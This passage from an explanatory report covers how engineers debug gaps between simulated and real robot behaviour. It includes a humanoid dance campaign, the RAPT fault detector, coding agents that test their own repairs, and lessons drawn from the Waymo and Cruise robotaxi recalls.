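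Engineers should also run the replay on the machine that failed, because robots of the same model can behave differently. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* (2026) compared two robot arms of the same model with the same simulation and found pronounced differences between the arms, particularly in the position of the gripper end and the joint torques. Repeating the replay on one machine shows how much that machine varies from run to run, and a difference from the simulator that is no larger than this variation does not explain the failure.

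### From one joint to the whole body

With the robot hanging, engineers move one joint at a time and check that the right joint moves, in the right direction and by the right amount. A policy outputs a list of numbers, and the robot's software may order the joints or scale the numbers differently. Zhao and colleagues call such errors silent bugs, because the program runs without any warning. Their workflow stores the joint names, order and scaling in a file kept with the policy. It also has a slider for each joint and can show two mirrored robots side by side, which makes a joint with the wrong sign easy to spot. An export tool from the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, instead saves the steps that process measurements and commands in the same file as the network, so nobody has to rewrite them for the robot.

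Sensors need similar checks. Shehata's robot measured a forward or backward lean of about 2 degrees while standing, which looked like a sensor fault, but a separate inclinometer confirmed the lean. The left and right ankles also gave different angles. That difference changed sign when the robot stood elsewhere on the floor, so it came from the stance, not the encoders.

Once single joints work correctly, engineers test a whole leg in the air and then under load. The leg adds gravity, linkages, and several motors drawing on one battery. Testing the full robot on the ground adds balance, foot contact and state estimation. A fault that first appears at one stage involves something added there, though the weak part may have been present earlier. In the invented case, the knee follows its targets in the air and falls behind only when it moves fast under load with a half-empty battery, so the engineers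 suspect that the motor runs out of torque as the voltage drops.

The table lists common symptoms with tests that can separate their causes.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Rotor inertia or delay missing from the simulator; too little damping | Give one hanging joint a sudden new target. A late start points to delay, a slow start to inertia |
| Sluggish tracking | Friction, command delay, a torque limit, low gains | Sweep the joint slowly and quickly while recording the current. Current at its maximum points to a torque limit |
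| Trembling | Wrong gains, delay in the feedback loop, noisy speed readings | Compare the robot's gains with those used in training, then hold a fixed pose without the policy. If the trembling stops, examine the policy and its inputs |
| Slow drift | Drifting position estimate, wrong joint zero, sloping floor | Compare the estimate with marks on the floor, then turn the robot around. If it still drifts towards the same wall, suspect the floor |
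| Falls only on hard turns | Torque or battery limit, slipping feet, turns missing from training | Check current, voltage and foot movement, then repeat the turn at increasing speeds |
| Failure only when warm | Changed friction, overheating motors, a drained battery | Repeat one joint sweep cold, warm, and after cooling without recharging |

Friction and delay are easy to confuse because both make a joint reach its peaks late. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) reports this problem on a wheeled humanoid. A sweep at several speeds can tell friction from delay, as in the linkage tests on a four-legged robot described earlier.

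Heat and battery drain are also hard to separate, because a robot that has been working for an hour is usually both warm and low on charge. If the fault disappears after the robot cools without recharging, heat was the more likely cause. Short tests miss such faults. The arm on Molnar and colleagues' robot could pull 14 kilograms in simulation, but the real arm's third joint overheated at loads above 10 kilograms.

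Falls in a single manoeuvre are the hardest to reproduce, as the humanoid Digit's failed backward walking showed. Engineers can get usable data from slower or gentler versions of the manoeuvre, as long as the robot can complete them.

### Change one thing at a time and keep the failure as a test

The engineers in the invented case change only the simulator's torque limit. If the simulated robot now falls in the same turn, their explanation becomes much more likely. They can then run the same software on the real robot with a full battery and a half-empty one, alternating between them so that wear and warming affect both equally. If they instead raised the knee's gains, slowed the turn and trained with a lower torque limit in one update, and the falls stopped, they wouldn't know why, and the robot might turn slowly for no reason.

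Some faults need two corrections at once, so a single change that has no effect does not rule out the cause it was meant to fix. Engineers also need to test a repair to an intermittent fault enough times. If the robot falls in 30% of turns, it would still complete five clean turns in a row 17% of the time (0.7⁵) with no effective repair, and nine in a row 4% of the time. If the falls return when engineers restore the old software, that is stronger evidence than clean runs alone.

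Engineers then turn the failure into a permanent test, in this case the same turn at the same low voltage. The old policy has to fail this test, otherwise the test does not reproduce the fault. Zhao and colleagues run fixed sequences of commands on each policy as well as random ones, because a good average over random commands can hide a failure that occurs only under particular conditions. They run the tests in both Isaac Lab and MuJoCo, which can reveal a policy that depends on one simulator's errors.

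Software faults need other tests. *Physical AI* suggests feeding the program an outdated position or a duplicated request in simulation, and overloading the robot's real processor in hardware-in-the-loop tests. If the simulator cannot reproduce a failure, engineers have to test on hardware, where trials are harder to repeat. Even 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

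### Eleven versions of one dance

One example is Shehata's campaign, published in November 2026, to teach a humanoid robot the Japanese festival dance Awa Odori from a single video. The robot, a Unitree G1, weighs about 35 kilograms. The dance lasts 43 seconds and requires the robot to hold its arms overhead and often stand on one leg.

The policy learned to reproduce this one recorded movement, so every change to the dance required more training, usually 1.5 to 2 hours on one consumer graphics card. The plan was to change one thing per version and test each version in simulation, then on the robot.

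| Version | Main change | Simulated success | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original dance | 98.3% | Fell after roughly ten seconds |
| 2 | Corrected randomisation | 98.5% | Finished twice on a foam mat, with a person steadying it |
| 3 | Drift-like noise in training | 97.6% | 22 seconds unaided on a hard floor |
| 4 | Smaller movements | 99.6% | Finished, but visibly unstable |
| 5 | Smaller movements, danced on the spot | 99.7% | Three complete runs; fell at the abrupt ending |
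| 6 | An ending in which the robot comes to rest | 99.7% | Complete run with no human contact |
| 7 | Weight of newly mounted hands | 99.7% | Passed under the crane, then moved to the open floor |
| 8 to 11 | Longer dances | 99.7% | Up to 9.7 minutes without a rope |

The success rate in simulation was almost useless for predicting the result on the robot. This rate is the share of simulated episodes that finished without a failure, and each episode lasted only 10 seconds and started at a random point in the dance. Version 1 passed 98.3% of these episodes but fell on the real floor.

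One early fault that looked like a classic reality gap was caused by a corrupted file. A policy that was excellent in simulation made the robot tremble, veer and fall. The exported file that carried the policy to the robot holds the neural network and 11 settings, including each joint's stiffness and damping and the robot's starting pose. The robot's software applies these settings to the motors whenever it switches from walking to dancing. The correct values matter because the walking controller uses leg stiffnesses of up to 300, while the dance controller uses at most 99.

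Under certain conditions, the training software wrote wrong settings into the file. Shehata concluded that random values from domain randomisation, such as altered joint stiffnesses, had ended up in the exported file. If a joint's stiffness should be 40 but the simulator is using 48, 48 is still a valid number, so the file loaded without error. The network in the file was the right one.

Engineers traced the fault to the export because each new export of the same policy produced a different kind of instability, which a fault in the unchanged network would not explain. Retraining would not have helped. They corrected the export, added an automatic check of each file before use, and repaired damaged files without changing the network. Another check catches files with no settings at all. From version 3 onwards, every deployment used checked or repaired files, and the unexplained trembling did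 not return.

The paper describes the trigger and the repair only in general terms, so other teams cannot easily test their own software for the same fault. They can still compare the settings in an exported file with the intended values, which takes seconds and needs no robot.

The G1's estimate of its own position drifts. If the estimate is 15 centimetres too far to the left, a policy that relies on it steps to the right to correct an error that does not exist. Training with ordinary sensor noise does not prepare a policy for this, because that noise changes at every step and averages out. If each reading has a typical error of 5 centimetres, the average of 50 readings is typically off by only about 0.7 centimetres (5 ÷ √50). Averaging does not reduce a constant offset of 15 centimetres, however many readings are used.

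For version 3, the simulator therefore added random offsets that stayed constant within each training episode, up to 15 centimetres in position, with similar offsets in direction and speed. The policy learned to rely less on its estimated position. Its average position error rose from 13 to 53 centimetres, and because part of the reward was for staying in the right place, its simulated reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4. On the robot, it chased the false position visibly less and danced unaided for the first time, until it fell in a section on one leg. Choosing the version with the higher simulated reward would have ruled out this improvement.

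Version 2 danced on a foam mat and version 3 on a hard floor, which weakens the comparison. Foam reliably made later versions fall, so the floor may explain part of the difference. The log for version 3 also shows only one graded run for certain. Drift of this size is a problem on other robots too. Li and colleagues estimated that their greeting robot drifted 10 to 20 centimetres, which used up at least half of its 20-centimetre margin for getting into position.

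The later versions cannot settle the question. Shehata continued training from version 3 but switched off the drift-like noise for an export and never switched it back on. Versions 4 and 5 therefore changed both the dance and the noise, contrary to the plan. Their position error in simulation returned to 11 or 12 centimetres, so they were following the estimate again. Any benefit they inherited from version 3 cannot be separated from the benefit of an easier dance.

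The robot also drifted during long dances. In October 2026, it ended a 9.7-minute performance about 1.5 metres behind its starting point, though the same policy had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata suspects a change in the calibration of the joints or motion sensor but has not isolated the cause. The obvious next test would be to train a long dance with drift-like noise.

This evidence comes from one author and one robot, with fewer than ten graded trials per version. That is enough to distinguish a robot that falls within seconds from one that completes a long dance, but not to determine how much each change contributed. The corrupted file is the most useful finding for others because they can check for the same problem with other robots and dances.

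### RAPT: automatic warnings and suggested causes

Searching through dozens of signals by hand is slow. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a Unitree G1 robot's measurements 50 times a second, flags abnormal ones, and helps a language model suggest a cause.

RAPT learns normal behaviour from simulated runs of a policy that already works. A neural network with an internal memory compresses the recent measurements and then tries to reconstruct the current ones. For each channel, such as one joint's speed, it gives an expected value μ and an expected spread σ. Leaving out a constant, the score for a measurement x is

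score = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

An error of 0.05 radians adds 12.5 to the first term if the joint angle normally varies by 0.01 radians, but only 0.5 if it normally varies by 0.05 radians.

RAPT raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its highest value in normal runs by five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its highest value in those runs by three standard deviations. It also flags measurements outside their normal range. Each channel needs its own limit because a fault in one motor can disappear in an average over dozens of channels.

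Engineers can set the limits from simulated runs or from a few minutes of normal running on the real robot. Limits from simulated runs show the remaining reality gap, which helps when debugging a new policy. Limits from the real robot hide constant differences from the simulator and flag only new events, but a fault already present during those minutes would count as normal.

After an alarm, RAPT traces the high score back through the preceding measurements to find which channels contributed most, and when. A language model receives a summary of this evidence, the joint movements and the task, and sometimes one camera image from the same moment. It chooses from 21 possible causes, such as a collision, an unexpected load or a delay. The diagnosis is for engineers to read afterwards and is not used to stop the robot.

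The researchers set the limits using three one-minute runs on the real robot, then tested RAPT on 78 other runs. They introduced a fault or disturbance, such as a push, an extra load or a motor failure, in 63 of these. RAPT with the range check flagged 56 of the 63 (89%) and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. The best of the other methods tested flagged 18. RAPT also revealed that the gains in the robot's wrists were set too low, an error the researchers had not introduced deliberately.

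With 63 faults, the true detection rate for faults like these probably lies between about 79% and 95%, so RAPT's lead over the other methods is real. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 32%. The alarm came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, and a robot that works for hours has far more opportunities for false alarms. These counts also don't measure how often a warning came early enough to prevent a fall.

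The language model named the right cause in 12 of 16 logs (75%). Guessing among the 21 causes would be right about 5% of the time, so the evidence clearly helped, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. The model's top three causes included the right one for 14 of the 16 logs when it had no camera image and for all 16 when it had one, but this difference could be due to chance.

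The 16 logs are also not a random sample. RAPT had already detected all of the faults, and the researchers chose failures that developed over time. That choice makes the test harder because it leaves out faults with an obvious cause. But the test is also easier than real debugging, because the researchers had caused the failures themselves and the right answer was always on the list. In real debugging, the cause might not be on the list, for example if it is a corrupted export file.

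### Coding agents that test their own repairs

Other systems let a language model make the repair as well. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs programs, controls a robot arm. After each run on the real arm, the system replays the same program in simulation, and the agent adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the relevant behaviour. The agent then writes several possible explanations for the failure and builds a repair for each in a separate copy of the software, so it can test many repairs at once in simulation without mixing their effects. It uses the results to decide which repair, if any, to try on the arm.

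After ten minutes on the real arm for each task, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, while the strongest alternative succeeded in 3. The agent had already practised extensively in simulation, so the result does not measure only its skill at diagnosis.

*RoboBuilder* (2026) tests something closer to diagnosis by having AI agents redesign their own small robots when a design passes in simulation but fails on the real course. For the model Opus 5.5, one round of redesign fixed three of six such failures, raising the share of simulated passes that also succeeded on the real course from 67% to 83%.

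In both systems, the agent can choose an explanation that fits the failure but is wrong. SimEX's agent judges for itself whether the adjusted simulator matches the real run. For example, the simulated arm might drop a towel because its grip is too weak, when the real arm dropped it because the camera was misaligned. A repair for the grip would then pass every simulated test, but the next run on the real arm can expose the mistake.

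## What have robotaxi recalls shown about testing before deployment?

When one robotaxi makes a mistake, thousands of others with the same software may soon make it too. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the car may drive.

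Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests heavily in simulation and runs a fleet of more than 4,000 driverless cars. Its recall filings of December 2025, May 2026 and June 2026 describe what the cars did and how the company responded. They do not mention what Waymo had simulated beforehand, so it is unclear from them whether its tests left out the situations that led to the recalls or included them and passed the software anyway.

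### How Waymo tests a release

Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one set of tests, which simulates how the driving software responds to dangerous situations drawn from human crash records, Waymo's own test drives and expert judgement. Waymo's engineers compare the software's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of a simulated human driver who is sober and attentive.

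These tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action, such as a car turning across the robotaxi's path. They do not cover closed lanes or flooded roads, and a robotaxi that drives past a row of cones may never come close to a collision. Waymo therefore has to catch such mistakes with its other methods.

Before a launch, Waymo holds a readiness review to check test results against set metrics. It then monitors whether the cars still meet those metrics on the road, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo releases new software to the fleet in stages, so a serious fault should appear while few cars have it. A rare fault can still go unnoticed, because a small group of cars may not encounter the situation that triggers it.

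### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

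In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones because they either failed to recognise the zones or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The first fault calls for better perception or better maps. The second requires changing how the car weighs dangers. If a car detects the cones but steers between them to avoid a merging lorry, sharper cameras would not help. Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to unrecognised signs, but it did not specify how many of the Bay Area cars had each fault.

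Waymo's remedy was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June.

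*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the entries continued, with eight more between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymo cars drove past cones into lanes closed for construction. The day after that, another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

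California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

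Waymo's filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in spring, and Rivers counts 11 over 40 days in autumn. These numbers show that the April measures, the June repair and the update of 6 November were not enough. The June repair may still have helped, but Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed in each period, so the rates of entry cannot be compared.

The 13 spring entries happened on only three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so several can enter one badly marked site before anyone reacts. Failures in a fleet are therefore not independent, which violates an assumption of the usual statistics.

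A fleet also encounters rare failures far more often than a test programme does. As explained earlier, 3,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000, even in a perfect simulator. If each of 3,871 cars passed one freeway closure a week and failed at that rate, the fleet would enter about four closed lanes every week.

### Floodwater, school buses and a hidden police officer

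On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). The fault was in how the software responded to the water it had detected, because on faster roads it could slow the car instead of stopping it.

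Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it had already begun using weather data and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. These restrictions lower the risk but don't repair the driving software, and they work only if a forecast or map identifies the right road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo said the final remedy was still in development.

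Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is the clearest case of a fault caused by parts of the software interacting. The software had one rule to stop for school buses flashing their red lights, as American drivers must, and another to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The two rules had coexisted without known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

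The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known incident, which occurred on 22 September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident.

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but that schools in Austin counted five more incidents in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the software update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had declared the update complete, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese,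 2026).

Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but weak evidence, because an incident does not always lead to a citation, as the first incident in 2025 did not.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerns how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car had apparently interpreted the signal correctly but did not keep following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

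### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The best-known failure of this kind involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, the standard response. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

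Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data. In the report that Cruise published in January 2024, the engineers concluded that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout. The software had detected them briefly but had not identified or tracked them as a person. It wrongly classified the collision as a light knock from the side, after which pulling over would have been sensible, so the car pulled over as designed. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

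A test that ends at the first contact would never expose this fault, because the run counts as a collision and stops before the car does anything else. To find the fault, engineers have to let the simulation continue with a person under the car, which many simulators do not model well.

The investigators also found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not explain it plainly to regulators. The staff relied on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that Cruise deliberately tried to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

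### Does a recall mean that testing failed?

Wilkins reports that Waymo describes its November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that after the May events, the company voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified regulators itself. There is a good case for Waymo's view. An ordinary recall reaches only the owners who bring in their cars, while Waymo updated its whole freeway fleet in two weeks. A fleet update can also teach every car to stay out of a closed lane, whereas a human driver who learns this improves only their own driving.

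The case for relying on road monitoring to catch faults is weaker when repairs fail. If that monitoring is the last test, passengers, construction workers and schoolchildren are part of the test. Their safety depends on how quickly the company finds a fault and whether it tests the repair on more than the incidents that prompted it.

Waymo also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. In its published work, Waymo counts crashes of a given severity per mile driven without a human at the wheel. It compares this rate with police-reported crashes per mile among human drivers in the same areas. A reduction of that size is hard to explain by small errors in the method.

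There are three main objections to the comparison:

- **Who did it.** Waymo's own researchers produced most of it, although the company publishes its crash data for others to check.
- **The benchmark.** Average human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the attentive driver in Waymo's simulated tests.
- **Deaths.** By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 200 million driverless miles, fewer than the 275 million without a death that the RAND calculation requires. Even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an 11% chance of causing no deaths over 200 million miles.

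A crash rate also leaves out most of the events behind these recalls. None of the closed-lane entries led to a collision, so they don't affect the 95% figure. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that a good average does not excuse particular kinds of dangerous driving, just as a careful motorist may not ignore school buses. Waymo itself accepts avoiding unreasonable risk as a basic principle. Before the school-bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company still recalled the cars. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a defect that justifies a recall.

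### From one incident to a family of scenarios

Engineers can turn a road incident into a permanent test, as they do with a robot's fall, and then replace its exact values with ranges, as in the cut-in example. For the Bay Area entries, a family of scenarios might include:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between cones | 5, 10, 15, 20 m | 4 |
| Other hazard | None, merging car, stopped car, debris, braking lorry | 5 |
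| Speed of the robotaxi | 60, 75, 90, 105 km/h | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Closure sign | Visible, hidden, missing | 3 |

This gives 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 scenarios, or 3,600 runs with five seeds each. Their main benefit is that they are easy to repeat for every later release. In the school-bus case, a change to one part of the software triggered a latent fault in another. A fixed set of bus scenarios can catch this if the simulated bus behaves in the ways that confuse the new prediction method.

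The engineers also need a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the car passed. A useful rule would let the car enter a closed lane only if staying in its own lane would have caused a serious collision, and would require it to slow down at once and leave when it can. A complete ban would be too strict, because entering an empty closed lane slowly can be better than being hit by a lorry.

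The cause of the incident determines which simulator the engineers need. If the software ranked the hazards wrongly, they can test it in a simple simulation that gives it the exact position of every cone. If the software failed to recognise the cones, they need realistic camera and lidar data, because the simple simulation would hide the fault.

| Failure | Link that broke | What the test has to include |
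|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | Recognising the sign | Realistic sensor data |
| Bay Area lanes | Recognising the zone, ranking hazards, or both | Cones together with a competing hazard |
| Flooded road | Choosing to slow instead of stop | Deep water on a fast road |
| School buses | Two features in combination | A stopped bus that seems about to move |
| Police officer | Acting on a signal after losing sight of its source | An officer who disappears behind a vehicle |
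| Cruise | Classifying the impact | What happens after the collision |

A family of scenarios covers variations of a failure that has already happened. Like the cut-in grid that left out motorcycles, it contains only what someone chose to vary. The scenarios above include cones but no police, so they would never include a police car weaving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic.
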